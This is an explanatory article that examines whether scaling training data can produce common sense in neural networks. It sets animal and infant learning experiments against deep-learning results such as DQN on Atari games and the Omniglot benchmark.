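# Can scaling data alone produce common sense? Deep learning and the data efficiency of animals

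## The argument and the terms it uses

Deep learning is a way of building artificial intelligence in which a program called a neural network learns a skill from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. For more than a decade, engineers have improved these networks largely by scaling, which means using larger networks, more computing power and more data. The results are impressive but uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, records that models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but that most experts thought such systems could not do useful household work through a robot.

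Critics of scaling think they know why. A cat or a two-year-old child copes with doors, boxes and hiding places after a short life and very little instruction, whereas networks consume enormous amounts of data and still stumble over such things. More data, the critics conclude, is not what the networks lack. The best known of these critics is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his part in creating deep learning. In a May 2025 interview, which Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes, he ruled out reaching human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs". (LLMs are large language models, the text-predicting networks behind chatbots.)

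### Common sense before language

Researchers have never agreed on a definition of common sense. In 1959 John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, proposed that a program has common sense if it works out for itself the immediate consequences of what it knows and what it is told. Most later tests were also limited to language. In a typical one, the program reads "The falling rock smashed the bottle because it was heavy", then the same sentence with "fragile" in place of "heavy", and must say each time what "it" refers to.

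In *Artificial Intelligence and the Common Sense of Animals*, Shanahan, Crosby and colleagues (2020) examine what a reader must already know to follow such a sentence. The reader needs to know what an object is to know what a rock is, to understand motion and space to understand falling, and to understand causality to connect the fall with the smash. Because none of this is knowledge about words, Shanahan and colleagues treat a common-sense grasp of objects, space and causality as a foundation for language, and they find it to varying degrees in many animals that never speak. They credit it to "a combination of evolution and learning" but do not say how much each contributes, which is the subject of much of the later dispute.

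Suppose a dog sees someone put food behind a short fence that blocks the direct path. *A Comparison of Detour Behaviors in Some Marine and Freshwater Fish Species* lists what such a task requires: the dog has to stop itself from heading straight for the food, plan a route, walk away from the food for a while and probably remember something it can no longer see. A dog that succeeds at once with an unfamiliar fence seems to know something about barriers and paths in general. But animal common sense has gaps too. *Detour Behavior of Mice Trained with Transparent, Semitransparent and Opaque Barriers* recounts how Wolfgang Köhler, the psychologist whose early experiments made the task famous, watched a dog push repeatedly at the wire when the food lay directly behind it.

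To distinguish such knowledge from a trained habit, Shanahan and colleagues look at how an animal handles a new task. A squirrel that is good at cracking nuts may have been born with the skill or learned it by trial and error, so the skill is poor evidence that the squirrel understands containers. Better evidence is solving a new task with unfamiliar objects on the first trial or after a few. If the squirrel needs further training on the new task, they do not count that as success. In machine learning, this ability is called *few-shot generalisation*, which means handling new cases correctly after seeing only a few examples.

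Their paper deals mainly with solid objects and sets social understanding aside. Cheke, Halina and Crosby include it in a chapter for the OECD on AI in the workplace. Their example is a driver who sees a ball roll into the road and expects a child to follow. *Common sense*, then, is a working knowledge of objects, space, causes and other agents that lets an animal or person act sensibly in new everyday situations. The word "new" matters most, because a system with a large enough store of old situations can imitate everything else in the definition.

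### How a network learns

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, each of which passes numbers to units in the next layer. Each connection between units has a strength, which is set during training. These strengths are the network's *parameters*. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026) that leading language models have roughly five trillion parameters.

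In each round of training, the network receives an input and produces an output, and a formula calculates the *loss*, a measure of how wrong the output was. An algorithm then works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each parameter would have reduced the loss, and adjusts the parameter slightly in that direction. After enough rounds, the loss on the training examples is low, but it may still be high on inputs unlike any of those examples.

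In supervised learning, people supply the right answers, for instance by labelling photographs. *Self-supervised learning* needs no human labels, because the network predicts parts of the data from other parts. A language model reads a stretch of text and predicts the next *token*, the unit of text it works with, which is about three quarters of an English word. If the model gave the actual next token a probability p, its loss on that token is −log p, which is about 0.7 when p is one half and about 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. Because the text itself contains the right answers, developers can train on as much of it as they can collect. Video is harder, as *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) discusses, because a model can spread its probability over a finite list of tokens, but nobody knows how to do the same over all possible next frames of a film.

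*Pretraining* is a model's initial, general training on a very large body of data. For leading models it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters and the amount of training data.

Developers then refine the pretrained model, often by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. The model makes an attempt, a person or a program scores it, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers also use this method to train agents from scratch in games and simulated worlds. DeepMind's DQN, which mastered a set of Atari video games in the 2010s, is the standard example of how much practice the method can require. Shanahan and colleagues note that DQN had to play far more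 games than a person does to reach human level, and that it could not apply anything it learned in one game to a similar one.

A trained language model can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, the text a user gives it. This is called *in-context learning*, and it does not change the model's parameters.

LeCun's own proposal centres on the *world model*, a learned model that predicts what will happen next, including after one's own actions. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports his explanation that a system can plan by predicting the results of actions it has only imagined. He connects world models directly with common sense, which Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes as a collection of models of the world that indicate what is likely, plausible or impossible. His example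 is a teenager who has never driven on snow but knows that the car may skid.

### Counting data, and what comes before data

*Sample efficiency* is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of competence. The definition is awkward to apply because learners start with different *priors*, meaning the structure, knowledge, drives or learning rules they bring to a task before seeing its data. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, sorts human priors into reflexes, assumptions about how to learn, and knowledge about the world, such as the expectation that it contains objects and agents with goals. In his account, these priors are the reason people learn some things so quickly. *From CAPTCHA to Commonsense* makes the same point using the No Free Lunch theorem, a mathematical result that no single algorithm is efficient at every problem. It follows that a learner is quick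 in one domain mainly because its assumptions suit that domain.

Networks also have priors, such as the arrangement of their layers and the training algorithm. After pretraining, everything a network has learned counts as a prior for the next task, so the same network can look data-efficient or inefficient depending on whether the pretraining data is counted.

The difficulty with animals is that nobody has a full record of what an ordinary dog or child has seen. *Controlled rearing* avoids this problem by raising an animal from birth in an environment where the experimenter knows and controls everything it sees.

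### The argument in four steps

With these terms the argument is short.

1. Animals and children reach common sense from little data.
2. Neural networks need far more data to reach the same competence.
3. Adding more data of the same kind does not remove the difference.
4. Therefore scaling data alone will not produce common sense.

LeCun supports the first step of the argument by observing, in the Meta AI article, that humans and other animals seem to pick up their background knowledge mostly by watching and from remarkably few interactions. How they do this is still an open research question, which *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning* (2026) approaches by comparing young children with neural networks.

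Patel gives figures for step 2. A person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour encounters about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, or about 50,000 to a million times as many. LeCun's favourite example is a teenager who learns to drive in about 20 hours.

The argument depends mostly on step 3, which has two readings. "The difference" may be one of efficiency, meaning that a network with a hundred times more data is still a slow learner. This is plausible, since extra data does not by itself make the training algorithm better, but it does not support the conclusion, because a slow learner may still acquire common sense eventually. "The difference" may instead be one of competence, meaning that the network keeps failing in new everyday situations however much data of this kind it receives. This reading supports the conclusion,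 but it needs evidence that token counts cannot provide.

### Why slow learning is not yet a ceiling

The *efficiency claim* is that networks need far more data than animals to reach the same competence. The *ceiling claim* is the further claim that adding more data of the same kind will never, or never in practice, produce common sense. Critics of scaling often make both claims together.

N(c) is the amount of data a learner needs to reach competence c. The efficiency claim is that N(c) is many times larger for a network than for an animal. That ratio can be very large and still be finite. If a network needs a million times as much data as a child, it will reach the same competence once it is given that much. The ceiling claim is only about the network, and holds that its N(c) for common sense is infinite or too large to supply.

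Chollet illustrates the gap with a lookup table that stores past situations with the right action for each, and responds to a new situation with the action stored for the most similar one. This hardly counts as learning, but the table can master any video game if someone can generate enough play to cover the situations that arise in it. Chollet says that unlimited data lets the system's designers "buy" skill. Patel argues in the Dwarkesh Podcast essay that even a very inefficient learner can be worth building, because a company pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of uses.

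The same lookup table also illustrates the ceiling claim. More data gives it more skill but no more ability to handle what lies outside the data, which is where common sense is needed. In 2019 Chollet judged that deep-learning systems resembled such a table, though he allowed that methods derived from deep learning might one day generalise better. Whether today's networks still resemble one is an empirical question that can't be settled by how much data they were trained on.

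The ceiling claim does not depend on the efficiency claim either. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports LeCun's estimate that a four-year-old has taken in about as many bytes through the eyes as all the text on the internet contains. Measured in bytes, the child has not learned from a small amount of data. LeCun still holds the ceiling claim because he objects to the kind of data, and text leaves out most of what video shows about how things move and fall.

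### Absolute and practical ceilings

An absolute ceiling means that no amount of data would produce common sense. Shanahan and colleagues came close to asserting one in 2020 for systems that learn only from text. Such systems have no contact with the things the words describe, and the group thought this was "arguably" an insuperable barrier to their ever fully matching people in common sense. LeCun said more bluntly in a November 2026 interview that text alone will never yield human-level AI, according to *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Neither statement rules out learning common sense from video or from acting in a simulated world, and LeCun and Shanahan's group each recommend something of the sort. An absolute claim therefore can't be tested until "data of the same kind" is defined. Once it is, a single network that acquired common sense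 from that kind of data would refute the claim.

A practical ceiling means that usable data runs out first. The efficiency claim is relevant here, but it needs another premise about how much data exists. If the network's N(c) is huge and the stock of data is smaller, the network stops short. LeCun puts nearly all the public text on the internet at 20 to 30 trillion tokens. He and Manyika also discuss adding data by hand. Developers can pay experts to write answers to common questions, but a long tail of other questions always remains, and a model that seemed brilliant can fail on a simple one because nobody trained it for that version. Chollet made a similar point about driving, where 30 million recorded situations were not enough for one network to learn the task by imitation. A practical ceiling can move, however. Patel describes reinforcement learning as a way of manufacturing data, since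 the model generates many attempts and then trains on the good ones. A more efficient training method would also reduce the amount of data needed.

Some critics hold a milder view than either. Ilya Sutskever, formerly chief scientist of OpenAI and now head of Safe Superintelligence, said in November 2025 that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people" (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Ilya Sutskever*). He expected another hundredfold scaling to make a difference but not to transform what models can do (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025). He clarified that progress would not stall, though "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). This view is hard to refute by citing rising test scores, because scores could rise for years even if models have such a limit.

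### Three replies

Opponents of the argument have three main replies. The first is that animals inherit the results of evolution. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, argues that they are born with highly structured brain wiring, which lets them learn very rapidly. The second is that animals and children take in more data during their lives than is usually counted. *Rethinking supervised learning* (2020) contends that observers therefore overestimate how much animals and children learn from a few examples. The third is that a pretrained network also learns from few examples, an ability that Cheke and colleagues already noted in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

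## How animals learn from few examples: experiments since 1949

The argument against scaling begins with animals that learn quickly, which psychologists were studying long before neural networks could do much. In several experiments, animals mastered a new problem after one or two attempts. Some had already practised on hundreds of similar problems, others seem to have inherited a readiness to learn one particular thing, and a few may have worked out the answer. Counting only those one or two attempts leaves out any earlier practice or inherited readiness, whereas the usual counts for neural networks include every example since training began.

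### Monkeys that practised learning

In 1949 the American psychologist Harry Harlow published an experiment in which rhesus monkeys chose between two objects. One object covered food and the other covered nothing. The food was always under the same object, whether that object was on the left or the right, until the experimenter brought out a new pair.

On the first trial with a new pair, a monkey can only guess. The result shows which object covers the food, so a perfect learner would make no mistakes from the second trial on. It would stay with an object that had covered food and switch away from one that had not, a rule known as "win-stay, lose-shift". Medin (1972), in *Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys*, reports that Harlow's monkeys were right on 52% of second trials in the first eight problems, barely above the 50% expected by chance. In the last 112 of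 the 344 problems, they were right more than 90% of the time. Harlow called this acquired ability a *learning set*.

By those last problems, the monkeys could learn from a single example, but only after a great deal of practice. At six trials per problem, a common length in such experiments, 344 problems come to about 2,000 choices. Harlow, Harlow and colleagues (1960), in *Performance of infant rhesus monkeys on discrimination learning, delayed response*, compared groups aged from 60 to 360 days and found that the youngest formed almost no learning sets and that even the oldest formed none at adult level.

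The variety of the practice also mattered. Medin describes an experiment in which A. J. Riopelle gave monkeys 2,000 trials on six pairs of objects. On new pairs, they then did about as well as monkeys with no training. In another experiment, Riopelle combined four objects into 216 problems, so that an object that was correct in one problem could be wrong in the next. Those monkeys were excellent on new objects immediately. The phrase "more data of the same kind" in the ceiling claim therefore needs care, because the monkeys learned something they could use elsewhere from changing problems but not from fixed ones, even though the changing problems involved fewer objects.

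It is less clear what the monkeys had learned. Many psychologists thought it was an abstract rule. Medin proposed a simpler explanation, that a monkey predicts how much reward to expect from each object and each side of the tray, then chooses the option with the highest prediction. After hundreds of problems, it expects a lot of reward from objects in general and little from the left or right side. It therefore attends to the two objects, and the result of one trial is enough to make it prefer one to the other. A computer simulation of this process produced learning curves and errors much like those of real monkeys, and Medin concluded that the monkeys mainly "learn what to expect".

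His account also fits the finding that monkeys with a learning set adapted only partly when experimenters switched the correct object partway through a problem, although win-stay, lose-shift would have handled the switch perfectly. So Harlow's result is good evidence that the monkeys learned fast because of practice, but weak evidence that they had insight.

### Rats, tastes and shocks

*Conditioned taste aversion in the cricket Gryllus bimaculatus* reports that rats learn to avoid a food after it makes them ill once, even if the illness comes several hours after the taste, and that the memory lasts for 18 days or more. Practice therefore cannot explain how quickly they learn to avoid the food.

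John Garcia came across this while studying the effects of low doses of radiation. Irradiated rats drank less in the radiation chamber, where the water came from plastic bottles, but not in their home cages, where the bottles were glass (Domjan, 2015, *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*). Garcia suspected that the plastic changed the taste of the water.

In 1966 John Garcia and Robert Koelling tested which things rats connect with which consequences. Their rats drank sweetened water from a spout that set off a light and a noise at every lick. The researchers then made some of the rats ill, with radiation or a lithium injection, and gave others an electric shock to the feet. Later they tested the taste separately from the light and noise. The rats that had been ill avoided the sweet taste much more than the light and noise, and the shocked rats did the opposite.

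The reversal makes the experiment persuasive, because if rats simply learned about tastes more easily, the shocked rats should have avoided the taste too. Several journals rejected the paper, as Garcia (1981) later recalled, so his team repeated the test with the size and taste of food pellets as cues. The shocked rats avoided the size, while the sick rats avoided the taste.

The 1966 experiment, however, had no control groups. Domjan explains that this was a serious gap because a shock might make a rat nervous of any light or noise for a while, and illness might make it wary of any taste, even if the rat had learned no association. He and Van Miller found that both effects exist but are short-lived, and in 1981 they ruled them out as the explanation. Each trained rat experienced either the light or the taste once, followed by either shock or illness. The next day it received the other punishment,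 so all the trained rats had been both shocked and ill before the test. The rats almost stopped drinking if the experimenters had paired light with shock or taste with illness. The other two pairings produced no sign of learning.

An adult rat has eaten many meals, so it might have learned from experience that what it swallows affects its stomach. To test this, Domjan and Gail Gemberling used one-day-old pups. The pups' eyes and ears were still closed, so the experimenters replaced light and noise with the feel of a cardboard floor. The pups connected taste with illness and the floor with shock, but not taste with shock or the floor with illness. A day-old pup has had little opportunity to learn such a pattern, so an inherited prior is by far the most likely explanation. The evidence is limited, though, as Domjan counts fewer than a dozen papers on the full two-by-two comparison, five of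 them from his own group.

Such a prior can also mislead. *Classical Conditioning* retells the psychologist Martin Seligman's story of falling ill after a dinner of filet mignon with béarnaise sauce. The cause was flu, but he could not stand the sauce afterwards. Seligman, like the rats, learned from one example because the prior had already narrowed the possible causes, but in his case it had excluded the real one.

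### What infants expect of objects

Common sense about objects is very different from an aversion to a sauce. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget studied *object permanence*, the understanding that things continue to exist when nobody can see them. He observed that babies younger than about eight months do not search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and concluded that they do not yet understand this.

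Searching also requires a baby to plan and coordinate a reach, so in 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman measured how long five-month-olds looked at a scene. The infants first watched a screen swing back and forth through a half circle, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. The experimenters then placed a box in its path. In one version the screen stopped where the hidden box should have blocked it, and in the other it swung all the way down, as if the box had vanished. The infants looked longer at the second version, even though they had already grown tired of the full swing. The experimenters inferred that the infants expected the box to still be there.

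Spelke built a broader theory on results like this one. She argues that humans start life with *core knowledge*, a few separate systems for reasoning about objects, agents, number and space. The object system includes the expectations that an object moves as a connected whole and does not jump from one place to another. In her view, children build the rest of their common sense on these systems.

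Critics object that looking time shows only that an infant finds one scene more interesting than another. In 1999 Susan Rivera and colleagues showed the drawbridge scenes to infants who had not first grown bored with the screen. These infants looked longer at the full swing whether or not it was physically possible, perhaps because it contained more movement. Defenders answer that in the original study the preference disappeared when the box was out of the screen's path, and that many experiments with other scenes support the same conclusion.

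Even if the defenders are right, a five-month-old has had five months to watch objects. The looking-time studies show that some knowledge comes early, but they can't rule out that infants learned it from experience. That is one reason later researchers turned to newborn chicks raised under controlled conditions.

### Betty the crow

New Caledonian crows use tools in the wild, and a captive one named Betty became a famous example of animal insight. *Shaping of Hooks in New Caledonian Crows* (Weir, Chappell and Kacelnik, 2002) describes an experiment in which Betty and a male crow had to lift a small bucket of food out of a vertical tube. The experimenters supplied one hooked wire and one straight wire to see which the birds would choose. On the fifth trial the male took the hooked wire away, and Betty bent the straight one into a hook and pulled up the bucket.

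The team then supplied only straight wire. The birds got the food in ten trials, and in nine of those Betty got it with a hook she had made. She fixed one end of the wire in sticky tape or held it with her feet, and pulled the other end sideways with her beak. She had used ready-made hooks but had never seen anyone bend one, and her only known experience of bendable material was an hour with pipe cleaners a year earlier. In a roughly similar task, chimpanzees had repeatedly failed to straighten a piece of piping until someone coached them.

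There were reasons from the start to doubt that this was insight, even though it looks like it. In all but one of her successes, Betty first spent about 15 seconds trying the straight wire, which is puzzling if she understood why it would fail. She had also grown up in the wild, and nobody knew what she had done with twigs there.

Fourteen years later, *Tool bending in New Caledonian crows* (Rutz, Sugasawa and colleagues, 2016) reported that 18 wild-caught crows made 85 hooked tools from plant stems. Ten of the birds also deliberately bent the stems. Most held the stem underfoot and pulled with the bill, but one wedged it upright in a hole and pulled it sideways, much as Betty had done. Betty may therefore have applied an existing habit to a new material. Rutz and colleagues do not rule out that she understood something about hooks, but they point out that the original experiment lacked a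 control task that did not require bending. If Betty had bent the wire in such a task, habit would have been the obvious explanation.

In *A New Caledonian crow (Corvus moneduloides) creatively re-designs tools*, Weir and Kacelnik (2006) gave Betty strips of aluminium. On five trials she had to straighten the strip before it would work, and she altered it suitably on four of them. A fixed bending routine would not easily explain this result, but it comes from only one bird and five trials.

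Hook-making is also a strange measure of common sense. *Can hook-bending be let off the hook?* notes that children fail the task up to age five and that most succeed only at about eight. The crow probably has useful habits with sticks that a five-year-old lacks, rather than a better understanding of the physical world.

Some of those habits have to be learned. Basic stick use seems to be common to the whole species, but in some regions crows also cut tapered tools from the leaves of pandanus trees. According to *The flexible, the stereotyped and the in‐between*, captive adults that were good with sticks but had never made leaf tools did not start making them when given the leaves. Young birds watch their parents closely and take a year or more to become as skilled as adults.

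Rutz and colleagues think the best evidence for spontaneous hook-making now comes from rooks. Captive rooks have bent wire into hooks, but nobody has seen wild rooks use tools to get food. Wild rooks may, however, bend material when they build nests.

### Stones in a tube of water

In a fable by Aesop, a thirsty crow drops stones into a pitcher until the water rises high enough to drink. Researchers have turned the story into a test in which food floats in a tube, out of reach. *New Caledonian Crows Learn the Functional Properties of Novel Tool Types* (Taylor, Elliffe and colleagues, 2011) reports that crows did not think of using stones on their own, but they learned quickly and then chose objects that would raise the water. Some threw away useless objects before seeing what those objects did in the tube.

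The same crows could learn that a certain kind of object brought food by raising water, but they did poorly when the experimenters made the link arbitrary, so that the object brought food for no visible reason. Taylor and colleagues concluded that simple association could not be the whole explanation, since it should work equally well in both cases. Garcia's rats also learned some connections easily and others hardly at all.

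In *Using the Aesop's Fable Paradigm to Investigate Causal Understanding of Water Displacement*, Jelbert, Taylor and colleagues (2014) tested the limits of the crows' knowledge. The birds preferred water to sand, sinking objects to floating ones, solid objects to hollow ones, and a tube with a high water level to one with a low level. But they ignored the width of the tube, and they failed with a U-shaped apparatus whose connecting pipe was hidden, so that a stone dropped into one tube seemed to raise the water in another. According to the University of Cambridge's *Aesop's Fable*, children solved a puzzle of this kind by trial and error, while the birds in the same comparison did not. The children did better because they were willing to learn a connection that made no sense.

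Ghirlanda and Lind (2017), in *'Aesop's fable' experiments demonstrate trial-and-error learning in birds, but no causal understanding*, reanalysed the published results trial by trial. They concluded that a bird with a slight initial preference for the kind of object that works could learn the task through ordinary learning from reward, without understanding causes. *Performance in Object-Choice Aesop’s Fable Tasks Are Influenced by Object Biases* supports part of this account, since crows' preferences for particular objects affected their scores and children's preferences did not. The reanalysis does not easily explain why crows failed to learn the arbitrary version of the task, but it weakens the claim that they understood how water behaves. Everyone agrees that the birds learned quickly once they had begun dropping objects.

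A better way to test understanding is to change the apparatus after the animal has mastered it. Shanahan and colleagues describe such a test with rooks, which had to pull a stick to slide food out of a transparent tube without dropping it into a trap. Once the birds had learned this, the experimenters rearranged the parts so that the old visual cues no longer helped. Only some rooks solved the new versions within a few trials, but their success comes close to few-shot generalisation as this debate defines it.

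### Where animals are slow

All these successes involve things that matter to the animal or that it has practised. Animals do less well on arbitrary laboratory tasks. Riopelle's 2,000 trials brought no wider benefit, for example, and Medin describes other cases. Monkeys learn much more slowly when the picture or object they must judge is a short distance from the place they must touch. They can learn to drop an object that has just brought food and take the other one instead, but in a few experiments they never learned the seemingly easier rule of choosing the rewarded object again.

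A person needs only one sentence of explanation to do any of these tasks. Macaques often need many rewarded trials to learn which response goes with which picture, whereas people who have heard the rule can be highly accurate on their first attempt. *Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers?* (Kumar, June 2026) proposes that people inherit this ability, because evolution gave humans a bias towards treating language as a guide to action. Kumar compares this to *instruction tuning*, in which developers train a pretrained language model on many examples of instructions with suitable responses, so that it can follow instructions for new tasks.

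Kumar offers no new experiment, and the supporting evidence is indirect. Kanzi, a bonobo who learned to follow dozens of simple English commands, performed at about the level of a toddler. In an experiment by Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten, children copied every step an adult showed them, including pointless ones, while chimpanzees skipped those and went straight for the reward. Dogs follow a pointing finger more reliably than chimpanzees do, and puppies follow it more reliably than young wolves do. Kumar takes this as a sign that breeding can produce a bias towards following human signals.

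These findings fit the hypothesis, but they do not separate the effects of inheritance from those of upbringing. Adult human subjects have had years of practice at following instructions. They are also told a solution that someone else found, while the monkey has to discover what the task is. A fairer comparison would give a person the same rewards as the monkey and no explanation.

The contrast nevertheless exposes a weakness in the first step of the argument against scaling, which treats animals and people as the same kind of fast learner. In LeCun's example, a teenager learns to drive in 20 hours with the help of an instructor and understands what the instructor says. A cat has no such help, so the speed at which either one learns is poor evidence about how the other does.

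### Solid results and good stories

Two cases of one-trial learning in animals are beyond reasonable doubt. Monkeys with enough varied practice can solve a new two-object problem after one informative trial, and rats can learn to avoid a taste after one illness. Domjan puts the number of published reports on taste aversion at about 3,000. It is also well established that several species of the crow family, once they have learned to drop objects into water, quickly learn which ones raise its level. None of these animals started from nothing, and no one recorded everything they had seen since birth. The experiments show that animals learn some new tasks fast, but not how much data it takes to produce an animal that can.

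The rooks that coped with the rearranged tube provide somewhat weaker evidence, which is promising but comes from only a few birds. Far more studies support the claim that infants have early expectations about objects, but researchers still disagree about what looking times mean. Betty did make hooks, but the claim that she did so through insight is anecdotal.

Animal research has a long history of stories that overstate animals' intelligence. An essay in Asterisk describes George Romanes, a friend of Darwin's who wrote in 1882 of foxes that took revenge after a failed hunt, and Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading his questioners' faces. Journals still favour impressive findings about animals over disappointing ones. Researchers also underestimate animals. Gibbons seemed unable to use tools because experimenters laid the tools on the ground, and gibbons' hands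 are poorly suited to picking things up from a flat surface. When someone hung the tools from a branch, the gibbons used them without difficulty.

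## The case against data-hungry networks, 2012 to 2018

Neural networks have had critics for almost as long as they have existed, but few people outside the field paid attention until 2012. That year Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a network to name the objects in photographs, and it nearly halved the best previous error rate on ImageNet, the most demanding test of the time. Marcus (2018) reports in *Deep Learning* that the network had 60 million parameters and learned from about a million photographs in roughly a thousand categories.

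This success gave the critics a new argument. Nobody could say how much data a network needed to match a person until networks came close to human accuracy. Critics could then compare the number of examples that networks and people learned from, and put numbers on their claim that networks learn less efficiently.

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) collected many comparisons of how much data networks and people learn from. ImageNet supplies hundreds or thousands of pictures of each kind of object, and the standard collection of handwritten digits has 6,000 of each. Children, who learn nine or ten new words a day, may need only a few examples to learn what a hairbrush or a pineapple is. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, trained on 28.4 million positions from human games and then played at least 100 million games against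 itself. Lee Sedol, the champion it beat in 2016, had probably played about 50,000 games in his life.

One of the critics' examples about common sense is PhysNet, a network that researchers at Facebook trained to look at a tower of two to four blocks and judge whether it would fall. After 100,000 to 200,000 training scenes, it did as well as people on photographs of real towers and better than people on computer-drawn ones. But it could answer only this question, while a person can also say what would happen if someone took a block away or bumped the table.

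Like the trial counts for Harlow's monkeys, these figures leave out earlier experience. Lake and colleagues acknowledge that people get much experience of physics by living in the world.

### Frostbite

Lake and colleagues' most detailed comparison concerns Frostbite, a 1983 Atari game. The player jumps onto moving ice floes to build an igloo piece by piece, then must get inside before time runs out. Geese, bears and cold water are fatal.

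DeepMind's DQN learned each of 49 Atari games from scratch, using only the screen and the score, and reached human level or better on 29. The professional player who supplied the human scores practiced each game for about two hours. DQN trained on 200 million frames of each game, or about 924 hours of play, and replayed each frame about eight more times. It still scored less than a tenth of the professional's score on Frostbite.

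Improved versions soon reached 83% and then 96% of the professional's score, but they also needed a lot of play. After two hours, the 83% version was below 3.5%, compared with about 1.5% for pressing buttons at random. It reached 19% after 116 hours and 46% after 231 hours.

Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum, who co-wrote the paper, tried Frostbite themselves. Each watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube, and within 20 minutes each had played a session that scored far above the professional's average of 4,335 points. The trial was informal, and neither man was a naive player. DQN also did especially badly at Frostbite, though it trained for just as many hours on the games it played well.

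Lake and colleagues then imagined giving the player a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score, dying as quickly as possible or beating a friend by only a few points. A person who knows Frostbite could attempt any of these at once. DQN would need retraining, because it has learned only which actions lead to a high score. This need for retraining matters more for common sense than the number of hours does. Nobody had run that test, but Marcus describes a similar one on Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. A successor of DQN that had learned the game failed when researchers at the company Vicarious moved the paddle slightly higher or put a wall in the middle of the screen.

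### One example of a new letter

In 2015 Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum released Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. In its main test, a person or program sees one drawing of an unfamiliar character and must pick out the same character from 20 drawn by someone else, all from the same alphabet. Random guessing would be wrong 95% of the time.

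*The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019) reviewed the results. People chose wrongly in 4.5% of trials, and might have done better if they had taken more time. The researchers' own program, Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), was wrong in 3.3%. An ordinary image-recognition network was wrong in 13.5%, and the best network of 2015, which had extra training images, was wrong in 8.0%.

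BPL represents a character as a short program for drawing it. The program picks pen movements from a library, joins them into strokes and connects the strokes, with some random variation each time. Given a new character, BPL infers the strokes that probably produced it, then calculates how likely those strokes are to have produced each of the 20 candidates. It can also draw new examples, which most human judges could not reliably tell from human drawings.

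All the programs first trained on other alphabets, and the gap between BPL and the networks widened when they trained on fewer. With five alphabets instead of 30, BPL's error rate rose only to about 4%, while the ordinary network's rose to 23%. The error rate of a newer kind of network, designed to learn from few examples, rose from 13.7% to 30%. Lake and his co-authors regard five alphabets as closer to what people have, since most people can read only one or a few.

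However, BPL had a large advantage. Its designers built in the fact that people make characters with pen strokes, and it was trained on recordings of the pen's movements as well as finished images, while the networks were trained only on the images. BPL's score therefore shows how much a suitable prior helps, but it does not prove that a network could never acquire one.

More practice closed the gap. One network cut its error rate to 1.5%, better than people, after its designers quadrupled the practice characters by rotating them and added distorted copies. *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) notes that most other researchers turned to an easier version of the test, in which the candidates come from different alphabets. *OmniPrint* (Sun, Tu and Guyon, 2022) reports that by 2022 the best methods were almost perfect on the usual few-example tests. Omniglot is thus good evidence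 for the efficiency claim and, for recognition, evidence against a ceiling.

### What Lake and colleagues thought was missing

Lake and colleagues argued that people learn quickly because they build models of how things work, whereas the networks of the time mostly recognised patterns. They still wanted to use neural networks, and they listed the ingredients that make such model-building possible.

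Two of the ingredients, which the paper calls "start-up software", are present in infancy. *Intuitive physics* covers much the same expectations about objects as Spelke's core knowledge. *Intuitive psychology* is the expectation that other agents have goals and pursue them efficiently. For instance, someone who sees an expert avoid the birds in Frostbite concludes that birds are dangerous without having to lose a life.

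The remaining ingredients concern learning itself. *Compositionality* means building new ideas from familiar parts, as when someone recognises the wheels, platform and handlebars of a strange two-wheeled vehicle. *Causality* means that the learner's model resembles the process that produced what it sees, as BPL's strokes resemble writing. *Learning to learn* is the effect that Harlow found in his monkeys. Networks showed only a little of it. After practising on 13 Atari games for about 18 hours each, one system needed one or two million frames of a new game to reach scores that would otherwise have taken four or five million. Lake and colleagues found, anecdotally, that a person could reach the same scores in a few minutes.

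One objection is that comparing people with DQN is unfair, because an adult has years of experience with objects and other games while DQN starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed, and argued that this difference supported their case, because people never start from scratch and a machine that is to learn like a person must not either. They took no position on whether the ingredients of human learning are innate or learned.

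This answer leaves the ceiling claim open, because if the ingredients can come from experience, a network with enough of the right data might acquire them too. Lake and colleagues thought this was worth trying but doubted it would work. They argued that evolution could change the brain's structure, whereas training changes only the connection strengths within a structure someone has already chosen. Building the ingredients through training might therefore be "unfeasible regardless of how much training data are available". They offered no experiment to support this, and they noted that researchers were constantly inventing new structures.

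### Marcus on data and common sense

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, listed ten problems with deep learning, beginning with its hunger for data. He invented the word "schmister" for a sister over 10 but under 21. A reader needs only this definition, and no examples, to know at once whether a friend has a schmister. Deep learning at the time had no way to learn from a definition. Marcus also cited his own finding that seven-month-old infants learned an abstract, language-like rule from two minutes of listening.

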